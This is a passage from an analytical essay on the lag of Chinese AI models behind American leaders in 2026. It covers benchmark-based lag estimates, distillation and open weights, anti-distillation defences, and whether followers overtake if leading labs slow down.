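Kimi K3 drew a stronger reaction. American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Users on Arena preferred Kimi K3 to Fable 5 for building the visible parts of websites. But Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself chose to publish, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). The strict lag of 4.4 months, which is shorter than usual, fits these results better than the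 Axios headline's claim that the American lead was gone.

The evidence is mixed on whether followers are catching up or falling further behind. CAISI found that the lag of Chinese models was growing, whereas The Decoder cites independent measurements in which it stayed roughly constant. AISI found that open-weight models were catching up on cyber tasks, but the benchmark crossings suggest that their overall lag has grown since January 2025. Raschka's comparison gives one of the shortest recent lags, 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. Later that month, Ahmed (2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*) warned that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could lead to a lag of up to nine months.

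### Looking back and looking ahead

The lags above mostly look backwards. They give the time since the leader stood where the follower stands now. Someone who wants to know how long a lead will last needs the forward-looking lag, which is the time the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. In rough terms:

backward-looking lag = score gap ÷ leader's past speed

forward-looking lag = score gap ÷ follower's future speed

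If leader and follower advance at the same steady pace, the follower needs as long to reach the leader's current score as the leader took to get there from the follower's score. On 16 July, Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind Fable 5, or 4.4 months at the leader's pace of 14 points a year. The best Chinese score had risen by about 12 points a year since DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, and at that pace a Chinese model would need 5.2 months to reach Fable 5's score. But from Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 to Kimi K3, the pace was nearly 20 points a year, at which it would take a little over three months.

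A forward-looking lag is certain only once the follower has caught up. The table uses Epoch AI's September scores to show how long it took for a Chinese model to score higher than some leading models.

| Leading model | Released | First Chinese model to score higher | Released | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | 4.3 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25 Jul 2025 | 7.2 |
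| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 27 Jan 2026 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 7 Apr 2026 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | Kimi K3 | 16 Jul 2026 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | None by 13 Aug 2026 | – | over 5.3 |

Thirteen models released since 12 September 2024 have set a new top ECI score in these data, and by mid-August 2026 Chinese models had overtaken ten of them. This took 6.5 months on average, with a range of 3.8 to 9.4. The true average is probably somewhat longer, because this figure excludes the three models that no Chinese model had yet beaten, GPT-5.4 Pro and two later leaders. For comparison, the first foreign navy to match *Dreadnought* took 34 months.

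Cloutier and colleagues think open-weight models are catching up much faster than before. They divide recent AI history into eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading model of each. They count 8.5 months for OpenAI's o1-preview, which opened the era of models that reason step by step. For the era of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, they count 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2. They call this a halving, though 6 is well over half of 8.5. The starting figure also depends on their choice of benchmarks. In Epoch AI's scores, DeepSeek's R1 had passed o1-preview after 4.3 months, and by that count catch-up times have not shortened.

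### Models held back from release

Companies often finish a model months before they release it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate a gap of 114 days for Anthropic's Mythos, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026 and counting Fable 5, released on 9 June, as the public version. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April but gave it only to selected organisations. Epoch AI's September list has no score for Mythos Preview.

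Followers also take time to release their models, so only the difference between their delay and the leaders' affects the lag. The forum discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* begins with the argument that China was less than two months behind, because Kimi K2.6 had beaten Claude Opus 4.6 on a major index, though the two releases were 74 days apart. A reply puts the true gap at about six months, because Anthropic already had Mythos in February, while Moonshot had probably released Kimi K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it.

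The reply confuses the two kinds of lag. Kimi K2.6 was not as good as Mythos, so the existence of Mythos does not change the date on which Anthropic's models reached Kimi K2.6's level. Only a delay in releasing Opus 4.6 could change that date. Mythos did increase the distance Moonshot still had to cover. A secret model immediately widens the score gap and lengthens the forward-looking lag, but it lengthens the backward-looking lag only when a follower reaches a level that the secret model was the first to reach.

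How long Chinese developers took to cover that distance depends on the scale and on when the count starts. With Fable 5 standing in for Mythos Preview, three scales give these answers:

| Scale | First Chinese model at Fable 5's level | From mid-February | From April | From 9 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloutier and colleagues' benchmarks | Kimi K3, 16 July | 5 months | about 3 months | 37 days |
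| ECI | None by 13 August | over 5.9 months | over 4 months | over 65 days |
| Raschka's comparison | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November, or an earlier model | up to 8.6 months | up to 7 months | up to 148 days |

The last row relies on the inference that Fable 5 scored lower than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka counts Kimi's lag from the release of Fable 5.1, the first leading model to reach Kimi's score, and Fable 5 is older.

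The wait from April, between three and seven months, is the most useful measure of how long Anthropic's lead lasted once others knew about it. A backward-looking lag measured in April would have been a fair guide to that wait, but it could easily have been too short, because AISI counts Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in cyber skill it has seen. AISI warns that its range of four to seven months does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump.

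Followers probably took longer to catch up in hacking than on the general scales. In July, Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models. Epoch AI's October result puts GLM-5.3 at a level that the closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from the result's publication on 16 October gives a date between mid-March and mid-April, around the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release, in August at the latest, gives a date before Mythos Preview appeared. So about six months after the announcement, the best open-weight model had at most just caught up with Mythos Preview.

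## How followers catch up: published methods, distillation and open weights

A company that matches an older leading model within months has rarely repeated all of the leader's work. To produce its own model, it can use published methods, hire people who know how to apply them, and train on a stronger model's answers (distillation). It can also start from weights that another developer has released, which give almost anyone a ready-made model the same day.

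### Published methods and experienced staff

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, a type of model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI revealed little about how it had trained o1, but several laboratories had their own reasoning models within months. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after the announcement. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of its speculative estimate for o1. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis of how followers keep up, had heard that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks, though this is hearsay. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

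DeepSeek published its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For an early version called R1-Zero, it gave its V3 base model questions with known answers. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked which were right. Leaving aside a second reward for correct layout, a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. DeepSeek then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

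The standard deviation measures how much the rewards vary. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. After about 5.3 million answers, the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Nobody had to write worked solutions for it. Any company with a good base model and enough chips could now use the same method.

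Academics released RoseTTAFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins almost as well as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, about seven months after AlphaFold 2 appeared. They had known AlphaFold 2's general design, but DeepMind published the exact architecture and training methods only on the day RoseTTAFold came out. On a measure of how well predicted shapes match real ones, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute.

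Just knowing that something is possible helps followers a great deal. Suppose researchers have ten equally promising ideas, only one of which works, and each takes three months to test. Testing them one at a time, they will need 16.5 months on average to find it. A follower that knows which idea worked needs three months. Even a follower that knows only that one of the ten works can safely keep going after five failures, when the pioneer might have given up. Ho calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record that other athletes soon matched.

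Experienced staff can narrow the search further, because they know which experiments failed, and companies seldom publish failures. Some have left OpenAI for Mistral, but many academics have moved the other way, to the companies with the most computing power.

Ho therefore doubts that copying methods favours followers much. American companies can read DeepSeek's papers too, so shared methods don't narrow the ten-fold gap in computing power. A follower also needs months for a new training run, and the leader moves on in that time. Ho cites an economic study in which a 10% rise in research spending by similar firms increased a company's market value by 2–3%, which is a small benefit compared with a ten-fold gap.

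Published methods and experienced staff can help a company become an AI producer, provided it can pay for the chips. They do much less to help it take the lead, because the leader already has the methods that followers are copying.

### Training on a stronger model's answers

In distillation, a strong "teacher" model answers many questions. Developers throw out the bad answers and train a "student" model on the rest. The student processes each answer one token at a time, and training adjusts its weights so that the teacher's next token becomes more likely. In the original form of distillation, the student also learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to every other possible token. Outsiders usually see only the finished text, but that can be enough to train a student.

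The teacher's worked solutions are especially useful for problems that the student cannot yet solve. In DeepSeek's trial-and-error method, if all sixteen of the model's answers to a question are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from that question. A worked solution gives the student something to imitate at every step.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the R1 project, reports that DeepSeek compared trial and error with distillation on a model with 32 billion parameters. The model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after large-scale trial and error, and 72.6% after training on R1's answers. R1 itself had learned mostly by trial and error, so DeepSeek had to develop the skill by that expensive method before distillation could pass it on.

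DeepSeek used 800,000 examples, about 600,000 of them reasoning problems. Ho puts the total at around 4 billion tokens, which is about one 3,700th of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. The company distilled R1 into students of several sizes:

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
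| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

(R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token. MATH consists of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond of graduate-level science questions.)

*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that the 32-billion-parameter student beat OpenAI's o1-mini on coding and mathematics tasks. The smallest student still did well on MATH but lost most of R1's ability on the other two tests. GPQA questions have four options, so its score of 33.8% was not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

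### How much computing distillation saves

Ho's best guess is that distillation lets a company reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. The saving can be much larger for a narrow skill. Without distillation, a developer would need orders of magnitude more compute in the first stage of training to match the distilled models' scores on MATH. For GPQA, the saving was only several-fold.

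The evidence that distillation broadly saves compute is weaker. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while training on a sixth as many tokens. Other improvements contributed, so distillation could have reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and users preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But the mini models often do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge. Token and parameter counts also don't directly show how much compute was saved, so Ho calls the estimate weak.

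If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and distillation makes that compute go three to five times as far, the follower is still short by a factor of two to three. Ho also expects followers to need their own trial-and-error training for long tasks. A leader can also keep its strongest model private so that followers can't distil it.

Distillation is attractive when chips are scarce because developers can reuse an answer many times. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to train a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The researchers also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

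That warning fits distillation, which can make a newcomer a producer close to the frontier but can't give its model abilities that no existing model has. Distillation is also the opposite of an entry barrier in Stigler's sense, because it gives followers a cost saving that the pioneer never had.

### Weights that anyone can download

A newcomer that downloads the weights of a near-frontier model avoids the cost of research but still has to pay to serve customers, as Thompson (2026) points out in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*. In July 2026 Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, and OpenAI charged $30 for Sol. If Kimi K3 needs twice as many tokens as Sol to finish a task, its price advantage disappears. Thompson cites reports that it does use significantly more, but doesn't say how many.

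The new owner can also train the model further, for example on legal documents or a company's own software. This costs far less than training a model from scratch and can produce a better model for a particular job. It is a step between owning a model and producing one, because the owner still depends on someone else for the next base model.

Some Chinese laboratories may have caught up partly in this way. In early 2026, AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs* reported claims from people in the industry that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5 built on DeepSeek's open models. One said colleagues thought waiting for DeepSeek's next release could be more productive than months of their own experiments. AI Proem could not verify these accounts and gave reasons to doubt the simplest version. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on about 15 trillion tokens, starting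 from its own earlier model. Moonshot may have borrowed more from DeepSeek's published design than from its weights.

A developer that releases a model's weights cannot take them back, because removing the download page does not delete the copies on other people's computers. The developer can forbid some uses in the licence, but it then has to find violators and take them to court. Anyone with a copy can also train the model to ignore its safeguards, and the developer cannot repair that copy. With a closed model, the developer can change the safeguards for everyone at once or cut off a customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that openly released capabilities spread "beyond any single government's control".

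The supply of new weights is less certain. Alibaba keeps its best models closed. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in July 2024, but by April 2026 the company reportedly planned to keep its next generation closed at first. Baidu became more open after R1 and released the weights of ERNIE 4.5. If all the leading open developers stopped releasing weights, people would keep the models they had but would fall further behind with each new closed release.

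### How much of the catch-up is distillation?

American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission on a huge scale. Anthropic made detailed accusations against three companies in February 2026 and added Alibaba in June. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, collected the figures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. The last column below assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Ho takes from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert.

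| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 288 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 billion |

Three of these totals are far above the 4 billion tokens that the models distilled from R1 needed. Lambert thinks 100 billion tokens could "meaningfully improve" the later stages of a model's training. But the amounts do not match the companies' results very well. Moonshot has built stronger models than MiniMax with about a quarter as many exchanges. This comparison is only suggestive, because the counts are minimums for different periods and no outsider has checked them.

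Followers can also switch quickly to distilling a newer model. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. If so, a leader that sells a new model to the public gets almost no head start before distillation begins.

The US government soon made the same complaint. In an April memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned of "industrial-scale" campaigns based mainly in China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander". In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3, according to Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026).

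Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that the company must then have trained a new frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes his reply and AI experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless". Xian counted from 1 July, but Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before Kimi K3 came out. That is too short to train such a model from scratch but could be long enough to add a final round of training on Fable's answers, so Xian's reply weakens the accusation without disproving it.

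In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The six are the four in the table, StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop quotes the agencies' claim that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

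China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations outright, but Chinese officials had taken a softer line in private. AsiaOne reports that when American officials raised the matter at a meeting in Chengdu in July, the Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against any theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitments.

Distillation is legal, and Anthropic agrees that it is a legitimate method. Companies regularly distil their own large models into smaller ones for customers. The American complaint is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict training competing models on their models' outputs, although the experts Shen quotes argue that nobody holds copyright in those outputs.

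People close to the matter disagree about how much distillation helped. A US official told reporters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Osmonbekov interviewed analysts who credited more efficient ways of computing attention. SCSP, which wants stronger action against distillation, accepts that benchmark scores alone cannot show how much of the progress came from distillation and how much from China's own engineering.

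Buying data may also explain part of the catch-up. AI Proem heard that an American laboratory might pay about $10 million for one or two months' exclusive use of a set of expertly labelled examples. After that, Chinese companies could reportedly buy part of the same set for $1 million to $2 million. If this is common, some Chinese models could resemble American ones because they learned from the same human-made examples. These are anecdotes too, but they describe a fast, cheap way to catch up without distillation.

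Americans also borrow from Chinese developers. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported in July that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models. One was Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. According to The Slop, a news site written by AI, Anysphere has acknowledged using a Moonshot model as the base for a product. Moonshot published its weights, so building on them is different from breaking a supplier's terms. Through such models, American newcomers can benefit from whatever Chinese companies learned by distilling American models.

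On the public evidence, distillation probably shortened the Chinese lag, but nobody has shown by how much. Ho's several-fold saving is substantial but too small to explain how companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute stay within months of them, so these companies must also have done a good deal of the work themselves.

### Defences against distillation

The clearest test is whether followers slow down when distillation becomes harder. American companies and officials tried to make it harder in 2026. By the time of its February accusations, Anthropic had built tools to detect suspicious patterns of use and was sharing information with other developers. In September the three American agencies recommended that all developers detect distillation, change how their models respond to it and share what they find.

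Anthropic put its strongest effort into hiding Claude's written reasoning. In one of its experiments, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%, according to 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. The second model failed 44% more often but still completed most of the tasks, so hiding the reasoning makes distillation less useful without stopping it.

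Anthropic also limited what new customers can do with stored reasoning and added a two-stage filter to block attempts to extract it. The company says the filter blocks fewer than one in a thousand legitimate requests. Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning face tighter limits, and Anthropic charges them for blocked requests. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts and says it turned away a meaningful amount of revenue, since distillers were paying customers.

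Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates that these measures cut the data distillers obtained by 90 to 99%. After a cut of that size, a campaign as large as Alibaba's, which collected roughly 288 billion tokens, could still collect 3 billion to 29 billion. The models distilled from R1 needed about 4 billion. Newer models probably need more, and Anthropic's figure refers to reasoning, the most valuable part of the data, so the defences may have hindered distillers more than this comparison implies.

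The best evidence that these safeguards had an effect outside Anthropic is the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5. An unnamed source in a Reuters story, republished by The Business Times, blamed the delay partly on the safeguards. This evidence is weak because it comes from a single source, and large models are often delayed for other reasons.

Moonshot reportedly switched to distilling Google and Meta models instead, as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Anthropic had predicted this in October, when it urged other companies to adopt similar defences. As long as one developer with a strong model has weak defences, followers can distil that model and lose only the difference between it and the best one.

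Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, just over two months after the leader had reached the same level. Moonshot could have collected its training data before the defences took effect, so the short gap does not show that they failed. Models that companies begin training in late 2026 will be a better test, though it will still be hard to separate the effect of the defences from that of the November chip rule, because both affected the same companies within weeks of each other.

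Congress has concentrated on who may use Chinese models. In October two members of the House proposed a ban on federal agencies using or buying them. A clause in the Senate's draft defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models by ten Chinese companies and any models substantially derived from them, including by distillation. Neither was law in mid-October, when *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reviewed them. Such bans could make Chinese weights less attractive to American software companies that sell to the government, but anyone who had already downloaded the weights would still have them.

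### Foreign yards and licensed drawings

Downloading a model resembles buying a battleship from a foreign yard, since both let a newcomer own something it could not have made. But Brazil had to wait almost three years for *Minas Geraes*, and Britain could seize the Ottoman ships before delivery. A download takes hours, and after that the supplier can no longer withhold the model. Thousands of owners can also use copies of the same file, whereas Armstrong had to build each ship separately.

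Published methods and staff who change employers resemble the drawings and training that Japan received with *Kongo*. The knowledge saved Japan years of design work and mistakes, but it did not greatly reduce the cost of materials for the next ship. Each Japanese copy needed its own armour, guns and engines, and took at least as long to build as the original. The Soviet Union had Italian drawings for a large battleship but could not make armour thick enough for its own battleships.

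Every time someone uses a leading AI model, it can produce training material for rivals, and distillation from this material reduces the computing they need. Battleship building had no real equivalent. A navy could study a foreign ship closely and copy its best features, but this did not greatly reduce the steel it needed to build its own.

AI still has a version of the steel problem, because every working copy of a model needs chips. The 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill the memory of about twenty H100s, and serving users would take more. A university or medium-sized company can rent that many. DeepSeek used about a hundred times as many chips to train V3, and the leading companies have the equivalent of more than a million.

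## Whether followers overtake when leaders slow down

In the first half of 2026, the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leaders, depending on the measure, but the leading companies were racing one another at the time. If those companies slow down, a follower that makes its own progress could overtake them in about a year. One that has kept up only by copying could stay behind indefinitely, because it would run out of things to copy once the leaders stopped.

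### A copier and an independent follower

The difference is easiest to see in two simple models. In the first, a copier reaches each level of capability a fixed time after the leader:

copier's score now = leader's score one lag earlier

If the leader halts, the copier draws level after one lag and then has to halt too. It can never pass.

In the second model, an independent follower advances at its own pace, whatever the leader does. It catches up if that pace is higher than the leader's:

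time to draw level = score gap ÷ (follower's pace − leader's pace)

Suppose a follower is 8 points behind on the ECI when the leader slows from 14 points a year to 7. The gap and the faster pace are close to the real figures for 2026, but the slowdown is hypothetical, so the results are not forecasts.

At 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points is a lag of 6.9 months. For the first 6.9 months after the leader slows to 7 points a year, the copier repeats progress that the leader made at full speed, so it still gains 14 points a year and the gap falls to 4 points. The copier then reaches the point where the leader slowed, and its own pace drops to 7 points a year, so the gap stays at 4 points and the lag is still 6.9 months.

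An independent follower that gains 14 points a year catches up after 8 ÷ (14 − 7) = 1.14 years, or about 14 months. One that gains 10 points a year takes 8 ÷ (10 − 7) = 2.67 years, or 32 months.

| Follower | Gap at the start | After 7 months | After 14 months | After 32 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 8 points | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Independent, 14 points a year | 8 points | 4 | level | 11 ahead |
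| Independent, 10 points a year | 8 points | 6 | 4.5 | level |

For the first seven months, the copier and the faster independent follower have the same scores, so a shrinking gap just after a slowdown doesn't show that the leader is about to be overtaken. The first useful sign comes when the follower reaches the level at which the leader began to slow, because a copier slows down there too.

Real followers both copy and make progress on their own. Suppose a company gains 14 points a year but would gain only 6 if it had nothing to copy. It could get close to a leader that gains 7 points a year but could not pass it. If the leader stopped completely, the company would eventually overtake it at 6 points a year.

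### How much time a lead can buy

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. He thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also thought that a coordinated slowdown would not necessarily make the United States lose its lead.

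But Amodei said that democracies can slow AI development only by the length of American companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party (Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). If they slow by more than that, Chinese projects could pull ahead.

The limit is exact for an independent follower that advances at the leader's old pace. In the example, the leader gains 8 points in the 14 months before the follower draws level. At full speed it would have gained them in 7 months, so the slowdown delays that progress by 7 months, the same as the original lag. A complete halt would also produce a 7-month delay, but the follower would draw level sooner.

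If Chinese developers could gain 14 points a year by themselves, a lead of that size could not provide Amodei's extra year or two. If the follower gained only 10 points a year, the half-speed leader would stay ahead for 32 months. It would make 16 months' worth of normal progress in that time, so the slowdown would add 16 months. Halting would add less than 10 months, because the follower would catch up sooner. A long, mild slowdown can therefore be safer for the leader's position than a short stop.

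It makes sense for Amodei to combine a slowdown with tighter chip controls because the follower's pace matters so much. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he asked Washington in his first essay not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on the use of data centres abroad. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he again supported both safety coordination with China and export controls. He rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

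The second essay also briefly answers the worry about China, saying that the United States has other ways to hold China back and that its advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026) endorses this answer in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Leavy (2026) disagrees in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Leavy sees two ways to win in AI, reaching superintelligence first or making the open-weight model on which everyone else builds, and thinks Amodei's plan endangers both. People had downloaded Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, three billion times in six months. But downloads measure use, and China could gain more users without having the best model. A slowdown would give China the lead in reaching superintelligence only if Chinese developers could keep advancing without new American models to learn from.

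Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never clearly defines a "lead". One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other uses more AI in its factories. Slowing the follower to protect the lead also has risks. Bauschard warns that a very large American lead could make China think it is running out of time to act, and cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, according to which Chinese leaders might respond by acting against Taiwan or disrupting American AI development.

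Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called the first essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. This complaint matters in practice because the Chinese government could join a slowdown and tell its own developers to slow down, but it would have strong reason to continue at full speed if it saw the plan as containment.

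### Homegrown and American-derived progress

The usual measurements of China's lag do not show which kind of follower China is. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (December 2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argued that people should instead ask what the gap would be if only American companies slowed down, after attempts at a deal with China had failed.

tilmanr and Schaeffer divide the capability of Chinese models into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The homegrown part comes from China's own computing power, talent and data. The American part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, training environments bought from American suppliers, espionage, staff who return from American companies, and help from American models. They think distillation deserves the most attention because it plausibly matters a lot and is relatively easy to fix.

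Their division differs slightly from the one between copying and independent progress. Distillation depends on how good the teacher model is, so it helps followers less as they catch up with a leader that has stopped. But a Chinese company could use smuggled chips to train a model better than any American one, and the chips would work just as well if every American company halted. Stolen methods fall in between, because a leader that slows down produces fewer new secrets to steal, but a follower can still build on the old ones. To slow down without losing its lead, the United States would have to stop chip smuggling as well as distillation.

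CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, believes that China's talent, energy and data give its developers the resources to rival American developers, but that export controls have left them with a large and growing shortage of computing power. On this view, China has most of what an independent follower needs but is short of computing power, the most expensive part.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), whose author works at the AI company Zyphra, supports the idea that Chinese developers could manage without distilling American models. Developers mostly use distilled answers to prepare a model for later training, and the big gains come from that later training, when the model learns by trial and error on tasks a program can check. China also has plenty of experts who could write training examples. The author suspects that Chinese companies prefer distillation because it is far cheaper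 than managing people, and says Zyphra prefers it for the same reason.

That is a practitioner's judgement rather than a measurement. Even if it is right, having to replace distilled answers with human ones could slow followers noticeably, because they would have less money for everything else. Anthropic, which campaigns for action against distillation, gives it a larger role, alongside talent and loopholes in the chip controls.

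The best Chinese ECI score has risen by about 12 points a year since early 2025. An independent follower at that pace would catch up with the half-speed leader in 19 months. But Chinese companies reached that pace by distilling American models and, in some cases, renting American chips. Without its overseas computing, Moonshot expects to release major models at most half as often. With less outside help, Chinese progress could fall well below 12 points a year, and catching up would then take longer than 19 months.

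### What more chips are worth

American companies have far more chips than Chinese companies, and they would keep those chips during a slowdown. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates the American advantage in AI computing at about nine to one and considers it more important than a lead of a few months in research. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes a similar argument, using an estimate of ten to one.

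More chips speed up research less than proportionally, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory with about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese one could do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good.

This estimate would greatly change the worked example. If ECI gains rise in proportion to research speed, then while an American laboratory gains 14 points a year, a Chinese one would gain 14 ÷ 1.9 = 7.4 by itself. Against a leader slowed to 7, it would close the gap by only 0.4 points a year and need about 22 years to catch up. The actual Chinese pace of 12 points a year would then have depended heavily on copying, or on progress being easier for a follower than for a pioneer. The assumption about ECI gains is a guess and the estimate of research speed is rough, but the example illustrates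 why the size of the lag alone isn't enough to judge how safe a slowdown is.

In Parrack's account, American companies could also adjust. They could use part of their computing power to match China's research effort, or devote twice as much as China to research and widen their lead, and use the rest for safety, security and customers. In the two simple models, the leader keeps to its slower pace while the follower catches up, but a real company could speed up again when it saw a rival approaching. It would need to see the rival in time, which is harder if Chinese companies keep their best AI models private.

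Pacing might not slow the leaders much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, and Parrack suggests that a steadier pace could avoid some of these setbacks. If Chinese models did catch up, the United States could still run about nine times as many of its own. That would be a considerable economic and military advantage, but it would do little to reassure someone who fears what a single very capable model could do.

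National chip totals can also mislead. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues that China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to match the leading training runs. CSIS thought China could match a run on about 100,000 chips, the size of xAI's Memphis cluster, and might keep up as clusters grew to 300,000–500,000. If that growth continued, a single frontier model would need millions of chips by 2030, which would be much harder for China to match.

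If American companies slowed down by agreeing to limit the computing power in each training run, the number of chips needed to match them would stop rising, and a pooled Chinese effort might stay close to the frontier for longer. The American companies would still have their other chips for experiments and for a quick restart.

China could also make more chips, but probably not soon. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that SMIC, a Chinese chip manufacturer, will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, with chips that are expensive to make and behind the best. If so, a slowdown of a year or two would end before domestic chips could speed up China's progress very much, but one that lasted into the 2030s would be riskier.

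### When AI does the research

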